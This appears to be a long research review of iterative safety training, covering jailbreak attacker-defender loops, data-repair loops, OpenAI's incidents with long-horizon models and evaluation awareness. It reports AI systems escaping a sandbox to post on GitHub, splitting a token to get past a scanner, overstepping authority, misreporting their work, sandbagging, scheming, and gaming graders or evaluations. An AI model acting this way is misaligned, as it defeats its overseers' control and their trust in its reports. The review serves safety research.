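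GCG's success rate fell the most, from 43.9% to 11.3%, but the final model answered 13.4% of the same harmful requests when they were unaltered. *DACE* (2026), which trains an attacker and a defender in a similar way, treats an attack that succeeds no more often than the unaltered requests as showing no jailbreak ability. By that standard, GCG had stopped working, and the remaining 11.3% mostly reflects requests that the model might have answered anyway. MAGIC improved least against AutoDAN-Turbo, which *DACE* considers the most demanding of these tests.

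Wen and colleagues also removed parts of the loop to see what the adaptive attacker contributed. The table shows results on adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak and harmless prompts from XSTest.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Attacks succeeded | Harmless adversarial prompts answered | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Trained on plain harmful requests, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
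| Trained against a frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Full MAGIC loop | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

The full loop was the least safe of the three trained versions on this test. Its advantage was that it still answered nearly all harmless requests, including those written to look like jailbreaks. A developer who ranked these models by attack success alone would have discarded the most useful one. The comparison doesn't show whether the full loop also resists new attack families better, because in their main results Wen and colleagues tested only the full version against them.

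#### Lifelong Safety Alignment

In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) started with RR, a model that already resisted most known attacks. Their attacker drew on strategies that GPT-4o had extracted from ten jailbreak papers. In each round, it tried to improve on its failed attempts and trained on its successes. To limit forgetting, the researchers then retrained the original RR model on the stored attacks instead of continuing from the latest defender.

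They tested both models on 100 harmful goals kept out of training, and counted an attack as successful if any of eight prompts worked. Training the attacker raised its success rate against RR from 55% to 73%. Retraining the defender then cut the rate to 4%. Training the attacker again raised it to 9%, and retraining the defender a second time cut it to 7%.

The paper's final result of 7% comes from the training partner, which never trained against the final defender. In the previous round, training against the defender had more than doubled its success rate. The second retraining also blocked only two more goals out of 100, which could easily be random variation.

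The second round barely changed the training partner's score, but it produced most of the improvement against Simple Adaptive Attack, a held-out attack that searches for a weakness in the particular model it faces. That attack succeeded 100% of the time against RR, 96% after round 1 and 38% after round 2. There was little room for improvement on the other four held-out attacks, since three never succeeded against RR and the fourth, FewShot, succeeded only 3.75% of the time.

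However, a judge model had rated most of RR's answers to Simple Adaptive Attack as safe, and the 100% figure came from a separate rule-based check. If that check looks for standard refusal phrases, the retrained model may have improved partly by wording its refusals differently.

The researchers also tried their attacker on LAT, another model designed to resist jailbreaks. The five held-out attacks succeeded against LAT only 2.25% of the time on average, but the final attacker achieved 60 of the 100 goals without having trained against LAT. A model that resists known attacks can therefore still fail often against an attacker that has learned new ones.

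### Old attacks on new Gemma models

Comparing successive versions of a commercial model is another way to look for accumulated robustness. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) compared four generations of Google's open Gemma models. An evolutionary search looked for the best attack for each of up to 288 combinations of attack strategy, encoding and type of harm. Mitra ran the search three times per model.

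| Model | Attacks succeeded after the search | Original requests without the search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1, 7B | 21.3% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 19.0% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 33.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 12.3% | 4.6% |

Attack success peaked with Gemma 3, where all three searches gave higher rates than any search on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. With only three searches per model, even this complete separation has a *p*-value of 0.10, so Mitra calls the pattern directional and doesn't claim statistical significance. The success rates are also uncertain because a larger model agreed with only 74% of the judge's harmful labels in a sample.

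The models' size, architecture and training data also changed between generations. Gemma 3 was the first to process images, which Mitra suggests may have disrupted its safety training, but Gemma 4 processes images too. The comparison shows that a newer release can be easier to attack, but not whether another round of safety training caused the regression.

Mitra then replayed attacks from each generation on the others. Attacks developed against other generations succeeded against Gemma 3 only 4.5% to 6.7% of the time, while the new search reached 33.7%. Some difference is expected because the search selects attacks that work on its target. But a developer who tested Gemma 3 only with attacks saved from Gemma 2 would have missed most of the weaknesses a new search could find.

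Gemma 4's weaknesses also differed from Gemma 3's. Cybercrime attacks succeeded 83% of the time against Gemma 3 and 2% against Gemma 4, whereas the success rate of misinformation attacks fell only from 80% to 53%. The low average attack success rate against Gemma 4 therefore doesn't show how often misinformation attacks still worked.

### Telling convergence from robustness

An attacker can stop improving even when successful attacks remain. CHASE and MAGIC both train it with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which makes several attempts at the same request and compares their rewards. Attempt *i* receives the learning signal

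*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

In CHASE, a refused attempt earns zero. If the defender refuses all eight attempts in a group, none scores above the group's average, so the attacker learns nothing from them. If attempts are independent, this happens in about 43% of groups when each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and in about 92% when the chance is 1%. The attacker could therefore stop learning because successes have become rare, and the flat curve would make it look as if the defender had no weaknesses left.

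The attacker's attempts may also become less varied. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) found that the average distance between attacks on the same goal fell from 0.211 before training to 0.109 after 24 updates. It fell just as far when the defender was frozen, so a changing defender didn't prevent the loss of variety. The study used one random seed, and a companion study, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), found no such loss at round 4 of one run. These mixed results give developers reason to measure variety in each loop rather than assume a loss.

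Theory doesn't guarantee that the defender is safe once the loop is stable. Wen and colleagues prove that the defender in MAGIC gives only safe answers at equilibrium, provided that a safe reply to every prompt exists. Their definition of equilibrium requires the defender to give the best possible response to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Training approximates this only on the prompts the attacker sends, so the proof doesn't apply to a defender just because its scores have stopped changing.

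Testing every saved attacker against every saved defender shows more than testing only the latest pair. *FORK* (2026) did this after four updates to an attacker and four to a guardrail that defends the system. The gains came early, and attack success then stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%. The most recent attacker wasn't always the strongest. An attacker from two updates earlier did best against the third version of the guardrail. These tests used the 65 training cases, so they show how training progressed but can't establish robustness on new cases.

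The most informative test is to train a new attacker, starting from a different model, against the finished defender, with at least as many attempts as the old attacker had. The new attacker's methods should come from outside the loop. Other teams can supply them, as in *Adversarial Arena*, a competition in which ten university teams built the attackers and defenders separately.

The developer should also run the old attacker on the original model to check that the attacker still works, and test the defender on harmless requests that resemble attacks. Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* that a model that refuses everything containing risky words can look robust on a jailbreak test. The invented results below are for four defenders that would look identical if the developer tested each one only against the attacker it was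 trained against.

| Test after five rounds | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training partner succeeds against the defender | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Training partner succeeds against the original model | 8% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| New attacker succeeds against the defender | 55% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Defender refuses harmless requests that resemble attacks | 4% | 4% | 5% | 60% |

The attacker that A trained against has become weak, so we can learn little about A from that attacker's low success rate. B's attacker is still strong, but B has learned to resist only that attacker. D also resists the new attacker, but largely by refusing anything suspicious. Only C has become more robust without much over-refusal.

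Even C has withstood only the attacks in the test. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) notes that passing a targeted set of tests doesn't prove complete robustness, although a single failure disproves it. The developer can strengthen the evidence by giving the new attacker more attempts and reporting how its success rate changes as the number of attempts grows. If the attacker's success rate against C rises from 10% after 20 attempts per goal to 60% after 500, C has made attacks take more attempts but hasn't stopped them.

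## Repeated rounds on ordinary errors and across model versions

Models make plenty of mistakes on ordinary tasks, so a loop can find failures without an attacker. A developer can collect those mistakes after each round and use them to write or choose the next training data. LoopTool, Programming with Data and MM-DataLoop all work this way, and all report rising scores. Rising scores are weaker evidence that the corrections generalise if the same scores also guided the training.

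### LoopTool: fresh data in every round

In *LoopTool*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to call tools. Calling a tool means choosing the right function, such as a flight search, and filling in its details correctly. They began with a round of reinforcement learning on generated conversations. Each later round had four steps.

1. The model attempts every example in its latest training set.
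2. Where its answer differs from the stored one, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, decides which is right. If the stored answer is wrong, LoopTool replaces it with the model's answer. If both are wrong, it drops the example.
3. For each mistake or replaced answer, Qwen3-32B writes four new examples that keep the difficulty but change the situation.
4. The next training set combines all of these with unused original examples and examples on which the model was right but unsure. Training continues from the previous checkpoint.

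Every round used 18,304 examples, so later rounds had no advantage in size. The table shows the scores on BFCL-v3, a public benchmark of tool use.

| Version | Score | Gain | Share of the remaining gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.19 | | |
| Round 1 | 71.20 | 6.01 | 17% |
| Round 2 | 73.00 | 1.80 | 6% |
| Round 3 | 74.34 | 1.34 | 5% |
| Finished model | 74.93 | 0.59 | 2% |

More than half of the improvement came in round 1, before the loop had diagnosed anything. Later rounds added further gains, but each was smaller than the last.

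For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained a version for just as many rounds on the original data alone. It improved much less, levelled off by the second round and declined after the third, which they attribute to overfitting. Repeating the same data therefore doesn't explain LoopTool's later gains. But the loop also used corrected answers and new examples from a larger model, which the comparison version lacked. They removed these parts one at a time to see what each contributed.

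| Version of the loop | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Full loop | 73.00 | 74.34 |
| No check of the stored answers | 71.30 | 72.61 |
| No newly written examples | 71.50 | 73.12 |
| Repeated mistakes in place of new examples | 72.38 | 73.43 |

Without the check on stored answers, round 2 would have gained only 0.1 points, because the loop would have treated faulty answers in its own data as the model's mistakes and written more examples like them. Training on new examples did better than repeating the ones the model got wrong, by 0.6 to 0.9 points. No version used new examples on randomly chosen topics, so it is unclear how much of that benefit came from targeting the model's weaknesses.

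The gains also depended on model size. In round 2, a version with 0.6 billion weights gained 0.7 points, while the 8-billion version gained 1.8. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to larger models finding more correct calls for reinforcement learning to reward.

The mistakes used in LoopTool all came from its own training set, not from the BFCL-v3 benchmark. But the researchers compared versions of their method on BFCL-v3, so they may have partly fitted the design to it. ACEBench, a second tool benchmark, is probably the cleaner test. The finished model scored 73.4 on it, up from 67.1, which suggests that the model learned something general about using tools from the loop as a whole. Without ACEBench scores for each round, we can't tell whether the later rounds contributed to this.

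The finished model did better than the original on five of six general tests, including programming and mathematics, and slightly worse on the sixth. But it did clearly worse on one part of BFCL-v3, where it used a suitable tool 61.1% of the time when one was available, down from 77.8%. It correctly held back 87.7% of the time when no tool was suitable, up from 78.7%. This resembles over-refusal, because the model was more reluctant to act in both situations. The loss is uncertain because, judging by the scores, this part has only 18 questions and the drop amounts to three answers.

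### Programming with Data: tracing errors to concepts

LoopTool identifies the examples a model gets wrong but not the knowledge it lacks. *Programming with Data* addresses this by building the training data and the test from the same map of a subject. Software extracts concepts from textbooks in 16 subjects, along with relations between pairs of concepts and chains of reasoning that join several relations. The first training set covers the concepts and relations. The test, ProDa-16, is built from the chains, so each failed question can be traced to particular concepts.

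One question was why high potassium makes cells lose their excitability. The model's answer mentioned the ECG signs but missed the mechanism, which is that sodium channels stay inactivated. A judge model classified this as a concept gap and traced it to the entry on sodium inactivation. The system then wrote training examples about that entry, and the retrained model answered correctly. If a model has learned the concepts but combines them wrongly, the system instead writes examples that spell out each step of the reasoning.

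Subjects with more errors receive more repair examples. Replay examples fill the rest of the training set and cover only relations that the repairs leave alone. According to the paper's methods section, the developers then retrain the base model on this mixture, but the results section describes further training of the first corrected model. The difference matters because further training would also give the repaired model more training in total.

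The researchers repaired nine models once each, and every model's average score rose, by between 0.8 and 32.7 points, with a median gain of 3.7. Llama-3.1-8B gained the most, but it had scored only 30.35% after its first training because it couldn't follow the answer format, so much of its improvement may be better formatting. Despite the higher averages, five of the nine models got worse at astronomy, three of them by 5 to 7 points.

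The errors came from ProDa-16, and the improvement was measured on the same test. The first training set left out the reasoning chains behind the test questions, but the repair data for a reasoning error spells out the chain behind the failed question. After the repair, ProDa-16 is therefore close to a test on the diagnosed failures. This also affects the comparison with other ways of generating data. With 5,000 examples per subject, the repaired Qwen-2.5-7B scored 72.1% and the best other method scored 56.2%, but the other methods had no access to the errors on the test.

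The researchers tested the models on two outside benchmarks that the repair did not use, MMLU and the Chinese exam collection C-Eval. They chose the parts that overlap with their 16 subjects, where broader knowledge should have shown up. On MMLU, the repair raised scores by a median of about 1 point, but this mostly made up for losses in the first round of training, and the median gain over the base models was only 0.3 points. The benchmarks may test different facts, but the results give little sign that the repairs helped much beyond ProDa-16.

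The paper's abstract states that the repairs don't degrade general abilities. For Llama that is true on MMLU but not on C-Eval, where its score fell from 60.6% to 49.5% in the first training and recovered only to 50.2% after the repair. The abstract also refers to improvements from "each repair cycle", but the experiments include only one repair, so they can't show whether a second would bring further improvement.

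### MM-DataLoop: 34 rounds from the same starting point

*MM-DataLoop* (Peng, Ju and colleagues, 2026) provides a much longer record of repeated rounds on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model that answers questions about images. In each round, the researchers and a language model examined the benchmark results, proposed causes for the errors and changed the training data by adding, rewriting, filtering or reweighting examples. They then trained a fresh adapter on the original model.

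Only the dataset and a memory of written rules carried over between rounds. In round 3, for example, the data had image markers in the wrong place. The researchers introduced an automatic check in round 6 and recorded no further errors of this kind up to round 31.

The table shows the best average score on five benchmarks at different points in the search.

| Rounds | Best score so far | Gain |
|---|---|---|
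| Original model | 57.72 | |
| 1–4 | 57.72 | 0.00 |
| 5–10 | 59.46 | 1.74 |
| 11–17 | 62.04 | 2.58 |
| 18–23 | 62.46 | 0.42 |
| 24–29 | 62.95 | 0.49 |
| 30–34 | 63.04 | 0.09 |

The first four rounds all made the model worse. In round 2, the researchers added 30,000 long image descriptions, and the scores on two benchmarks with short answers fell about 25 points below the original model's. But the first 17 rounds together added 4.3 points to the best score, and the next 17 added 1.0.

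Some diagnoses were wrong. In round 19, a language model rated 82.6% of the 192,000 maths examples as low quality. Peng and colleagues found that the low ratings reflected short answers, which averaged 20 characters. Removing the lowest-rated group in round 22 left the trained model 0.64 points below its score in round 17.

The late gains are hard to distinguish from chance. Round 29 scored 62.95 after the researchers removed about 10,000 examples that a model had flagged. When they removed the same number at random, three attempts scored 62.93, 62.87 and 62.42.

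They also compared eight guided rounds with two sets of eight random changes, all starting from the dataset of round 23. The guided rounds produced the best single score, 62.95 against 62.64 and 62.73. But the random changes averaged higher, 62.35 and 62.24 against 62.13, and none of the differences was statistically significant. So by this stage, diagnosing errors had no measurable advantage over trying changes at random. The comparison doesn't cover the first 23 rounds, which produced most of the improvement. Careful data selection did matter overall, since training on the full pool of 497,000 examples scored only 60.1.

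The same five benchmarks guided the loop and measured its results, so none was a held-out test. The final score of 63.04 is also the best of 34 attempts, and choosing the best tends to inflate the score, as explained earlier for reused tests. Most of the improvement came from MMBench, a multiple-choice benchmark, where the score rose from 55.1 to 73.5. That accounts for 3.7 of the 5.3 points gained on average. Scores on two other benchmarks fell slightly. In round 29, scores on the groups of questions with answer options rose by an average of 3.7 points, while scores on those with free-form answers fell by 2.1. The model may mainly have become better at answering multiple-choice questions.

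### OpenAI's incidents with a long-horizon model

Developers of commercial models also learn from failures in use, and can respond by adding controls around a model as well as by retraining it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes one such response. The company had given some staff access to an unreleased model that could work alone for very long periods, and the model did things that existing tests had not revealed.

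In one case, OpenAI entered the model in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, but the challenge's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to cut it off from the outside, and then submitted its result on GitHub.

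In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions from the software that evaluated them. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained an authentication token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them only when its program ran. It told the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes.

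- It built new tests from the incidents.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better, having found that its models forgot them more in long runs.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look harmless on its own. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user.
- It gave users a clearer view of what the model had done.

OpenAI then reran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions and that the ones they missed were low-severity, but it gives no figures. In one of the missed cases, the model logged into other machines without a good reason. In another, it tried to stop every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. OpenAI restored limited internal access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the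 next several weeks.

The rerun tested the model in situations where OpenAI already knew it had misbehaved, so the test was close to the diagnosed failures. It is better evidence for the monitor than for the retraining, because the model was still attempting misaligned actions for the safeguards to catch. OpenAI also found that improving on the incident-based tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This would be stronger evidence that the corrections generalised, but readers can't judge the size of the effect without numbers.

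Better memory for instructions may have dealt with part of the cause, but forgetting is unlikely to be the whole explanation, at least in the token case. The scanner had just blocked the model, and the model explained how it was evading the block, so it can hardly have forgotten the restriction.

### A newer version that did worse

In September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of similar behaviour. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope, and the other tested whether it reported its actions accurately.

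Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, says the model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and inaccurately described what it had done. It had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to stop short when a task becomes difficult, so a single average score could have hidden the regression. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and having it persist with hard tasks.

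The public evidence doesn't establish that OpenAI caused the overreach by correcting the laziness. The July incidents and the Astra decision show what OpenAI found and decided, but not what caused the behaviour. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that OpenAI was still investigating the cause of Astra's problems and hoped to reuse its base model for later versions. OpenAI could test whether training against laziness causes overreach by training two versions from that base, one with that training and one without, and comparing how often each exceeds its authority.

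### Removing the symptom or the cause

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing the long-horizon model and for describing the incidents candidly. But he argues that the response doesn't fix the main problem behind the incidents, which is that the model will get round its instructions and restrictions whenever this helps it finish a task. In his view, developers can close the gaps it used, but a more capable model will find others. He accepts monitoring as one layer of defence but not as a medium- or long-term solution. He writes that a developer who keeps patching the latest issue is "sitting on a time bomb", but that iteration can work if it uncovers the underlying problem.

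OpenAI's account contains an answer to him, though OpenAI didn't write it as a reply. No fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so OpenAI combines testing before deployment with limited use, monitoring and the ability to pause. Each stage should produce better evidence before more people get access. If retraining doesn't fully remove the bad tendency, monitoring may still stop its effects. OpenAI doesn't present monitoring as a replacement for correcting the model. In a separate statement on AI policy, it commits to technical work on alignment as well as to monitoring and defensive systems.

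Both positions allow for a monitor, but they differ on whether the rounds also make the models less inclined to get round restrictions. Knowing how earlier models behaved would help, but OpenAI's account is ambiguous. OpenAI says that earlier models simply stopped when they reached a restriction, but also that they failed to find a weakness in the sandbox before giving up. If they stopped without trying, the tendency to get round restrictions may be new and may come from training for persistence. If they tried and failed, the tendency is older, and the new model was just better at acting on it. Mowshowitz takes the second possibility seriously and argues that a failed search for an escape route is already a sign of misalignment.

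Later events fit parts of both arguments. In August, OpenAI tightened its sandboxes, network access and permissions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in its internet restrictions, as Mowshowitz had predicted a model would, and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Monitoring had detected what the restrictions missed, as OpenAI intended, though the response was slow. The agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra, and its training may have differed from that of the model in the July account. Without rates for comparable models, the incident can't show whether the tendency was becoming weaker or stronger.

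A developer could measure this by counting attempts to get round restrictions, including failed ones. The invented figures below are for 100 long runs in a sealed copy of the working environment.

| Measurement | Before correction | Only the symptom removed | Cause reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with attempts at familiar restrictions, monitor off | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| Runs with attempts at new kinds of restriction, monitor off | 30 | 28 | 6 |
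| Runs with successful attempts at familiar restrictions, monitor on | 12 | 1 | 1 |

The familiar restrictions would be scanners and sandboxes like those in the incidents, and a new one might be a spending limit or a rule that a colleague must approve a change. The two corrected models behave identically on the familiar restrictions, with or without the monitor. They differ only on the new ones, because one model has learned to leave scanners and sandboxes alone while the other has become less inclined to get round restrictions in general.

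The timing of the attempts would help identify the cause. If the model forgets its instructions, attempts should become more common late in a run and less common when the developer repeats the instructions. If it has learned to persist regardless of the consequences, attempts should follow soon after something blocks its progress, even if it has just read the rule. A developer who found the second pattern would have little reason to expect better memory to solve the problem.

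Counting each model version's attempts at new restrictions, before any corrections specific to that version, would also show whether the tendency is weakening across versions. The tasks and run lengths should stay the same, because a model that works for longer has more chances to make an attempt.

The count should come from complete records of the model's actions. Mowshowitz points out that many known escapes came to light because the models announced that they had finished a task. A fall in reported incidents could therefore mean that models misbehave less or that they reveal less of what they do. GPT-6.1 Astra's inaccurate accounts of its own work make the second possibility harder to dismiss.

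## When a model recognises the test

Researchers can count how often a model tries to get round restrictions in a sealed copy of its working environment, but the count is informative only if the model behaves there as it would in the real one. The model may notice that the files are invented or that an obstacle looks planted, and realise it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it can change how a model behaves on any test, including a held-out one.

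### Two ways to earn the same score

Training can penalise only the bad behaviour that the developer detects. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *a* of the situations that look like tests and a share *b* of those that look like ordinary work. If a share *t* of the training situations look like tests, and the grader catches a share *d* of all misbehaviour, the model receives a penalty in this share of training situations:

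*d* × [ *t* × *a* + (1 − *t*) × *b* ].

If every training situation looks like a test, *t* is 1 and *b* drops out of the formula. A model that never misbehaves then earns the same reward as one that behaves well in tests but misbehaves in 30% of ordinary situations. If a tenth of the training situations look like ordinary work, the second model misbehaves in 3% of all training situations, which gives training something to correct. A held-out test also can't distinguish the two models if it looks like a test, even when its subject is new.

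A model uses the same weights in every situation, so training it to behave better in tests may also improve its behaviour in ordinary work. But if the model can already tell tests from ordinary work, training can more easily change its behaviour in tests alone. After safety training, Anthropic's reward-hacking models behaved well in chat but not as agents, which shows that a correction can depend on the setting.

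*Sleeper Agents* (2024) created such a dependence on purpose by training models to misbehave only when the prompt contained a trigger. Adversarial training stopped the misbehaviour on prompts without the trigger, but it could teach the models to recognise the real trigger more precisely. Gautam and colleagues later removed most of a similar dependence, but they knew the trigger and put it in the training data. A developer worried about evaluation awareness usually doesn't know which signs of testing the model relies on.

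### The anti-scheming study

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025) tested how far a successful correction depended on evaluation awareness. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to avoid covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming. They used deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to reason about written principles against such behaviour before acting. On 26 out-of-distribution evaluations, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

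The correction also made the models more aware of being tested. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research (2025) said that some of the study's alignment training at least doubled this awareness. At an early selection stage, the researchers had filtered out examples that showed awareness, but it still rose, so the model probably wasn't just copying it from the training data.

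To estimate the effect of awareness, the researchers edited the model's written reasoning. Covert behaviour increased when they removed passages in which the model recognised a test, and decreased when they inserted such passages from other transcripts. Hobbhahn described both changes as statistically clear, but neither edit eliminated the behaviour or made it occur every time. He suggested that the model may weigh several goals at once, or that deleting the visible passages may not remove all of its awareness.

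The edits show that awareness affects covert behaviour, but not how much of the fall in that behaviour it caused. Suppose the original model recognised the test in 20% of conversations, and acted covertly in 5% of those and 15% of the rest. Its overall rate of covert action would be 13%. Doubling awareness to 40%, with no other change, would lower the rate only to 11%. Even if the model recognised every test, the rate would be 5%, well above 0.4%.

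On these invented figures, the correction must have changed the model's behaviour as well as its awareness of being tested. But behaviour might have improved only where the model recognised a test. If the model recognised nearly every test without saying so, a rate of 0.4% would be possible without any improvement in ordinary use. The study concludes that awareness may have caused part of the fall.

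### Awareness without a correction

Models can also become more aware of tests before anyone tries to correct their behaviour. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines a stretch of o3's training that focused on capabilities, contained no alignment environments, and came before any safety training. Over that stretch, the share of answers in which the model mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests and stayed at zero on capability tests.

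Schoen and Nitishinskaya also measured "metagaming", a broader category covering any reasoning about grading or oversight outside the scenario. It increased on both kinds of test. In one environment, they told the model that it was being evaluated and that a high score would block its deployment. Awareness rose over training in this version but not in one where a low score would block deployment. Reinforcement learning may encourage such reasoning because a model can earn more reward by guessing how it will be graded. Hobbhahn reported that the model regularly searched its files for the grading script.

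Recognising a test didn't reliably make this model behave better. In many alignment tests, its rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed high during the capabilities training. The model could also recognise an alignment test and wrongly conclude that it should follow a dangerous instruction.

The results after alignment training are harder to interpret. In a task that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to be honest, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. In the task about blocked deployment, however, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%.

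Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that a model could get through alignment training by reasoning about the grader instead of the user's interests. When it guesses wrong about what the grader rewards, correcting that guess may be easier than learning the intended motive. Each round of a correction loop could then improve the model's understanding of the tests without improving its behaviour elsewhere very much.

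### Measuring awareness

The simplest way to measure whether a model can recognise a test is to show it a transcript and ask whether the transcript comes from one. Needham and colleagues used this method in 2025. They proposed that developers track evaluation awareness as a separate metric, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. A model that answers correctly when asked may still never consider the question during its work.

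Counting mentions of testing in the model's written reasoning measures recognition more directly, and many published figures come from such counts. Forkast reports that Apollo found these mentions in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. The newer model may recognise fewer tests, or it may mention fewer of those it recognises. Mentions can also become harder to count when a model's wording changes. During its capabilities training, o3 increasingly used terms such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to oversight from outside the scenario, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to find these references.

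Models can recognise a test without saying so. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, an overview on the forum LessWrong, cites Anthropic's Mythos, which behaved as if it recognised a test but didn't mention it in its reasoning. Researchers therefore also examine models' internal activity. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property, such as awareness, from this activity. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* used probes and activation steering on open-weight models, most of which almost never mentioned being tested.

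Steering a model's internal activity can show whether awareness of a test affects its behaviour. In a system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Anthropic describes weakening a pattern in this activity that distinguished testing from conversation. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. Random changes had much smaller effects, so general disruption probably doesn't explain the result. Even with the pattern weakened, the model misbehaved less than Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally did, which suggests that its good conduct didn't depend entirely on that pattern.

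The latest evidence from developers suggests the problem is growing. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the company's methods for testing models and the limits of each. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI finds each generation of models better at noticing inconsistent tool outputs, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular response.

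Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. Mowshowitz suspects that the model also held back on some biology tests. Outside evaluators got mixed results, which fit his suspicion but could also be due to differences between their tests.

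### When awareness lowers the score

Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. The test measured whether a model working as an agent respected warnings, and the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae.

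Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases but only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. The model's view of the test's purpose mattered more than whether it recognised a test. It succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly inferred that it should respect warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it thought the test was about resisting prompt injection, where ignoring an unexpected instruction is often right.

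Differences in case difficulty could explain these figures, so Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the models. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the correct objective substantially raised the success rate, and naming the incorrect one substantially lowered it. This is good evidence that a model's guess about the objective affects its behaviour. It doesn't establish that wrong guesses caused the whole gap, because the test cases and real cases were only approximately comparable.

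*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar difference in Qwen3-32B. The model was 24 to 46 points more likely to comply with a request when its reasoning described the request as a test of its abilities rather than a test of its boundaries. Steering against "awareness" as a single quantity could therefore mix two opposite effects.

When a model recognises a test, a low score can lead to a wrong diagnosis. Suppose a developer sees a model ignore warnings in a test and trains it on several hundred cases from that test. The score may rise because the model learns what the test rewards, even if it already followed most warnings in real use. Before building the correction, the developer should check how the model interpreted the test's purpose and look for the same failure in production records.

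### Rejecting a model and training against a detector

A detector for hidden misbehaviour or unspoken awareness of being tested could help a developer tell real improvement from behaviour that depends on the test. The developer could run it on the finished model and reject the model if it fails, or reward the model during training for passing. Using the detector in training may remove more of the bad behaviour, but it also rewards any change that evades the detector. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training against a model's written reasoning or against probes may make the model better at avoiding detection.

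Bayes' rule shows how much a pass is worth in each case. Call a model "improved" if it behaves better everywhere and "conditional" if it behaves better only when it sees signs of testing. If π is the share of improved models before the detector runs, *g* the share of improved models that pass, and *c* the share of conditional models that pass, then

probability that a passing model is improved = π*g* / [ π*g* + (1 − π)*c* ].

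Suppose both kinds are equally likely at first. The pass rates below are invented.

| Use of the detector | Improved models pass | Conditional models pass | Chance that a passing model is improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on a finished model | 95% | 20% | 83% |
| Repeated checks, with a new recipe after each rejection | 95% | 40% | 70% |
| Part of the training objective | 99% | 90% | 52% |

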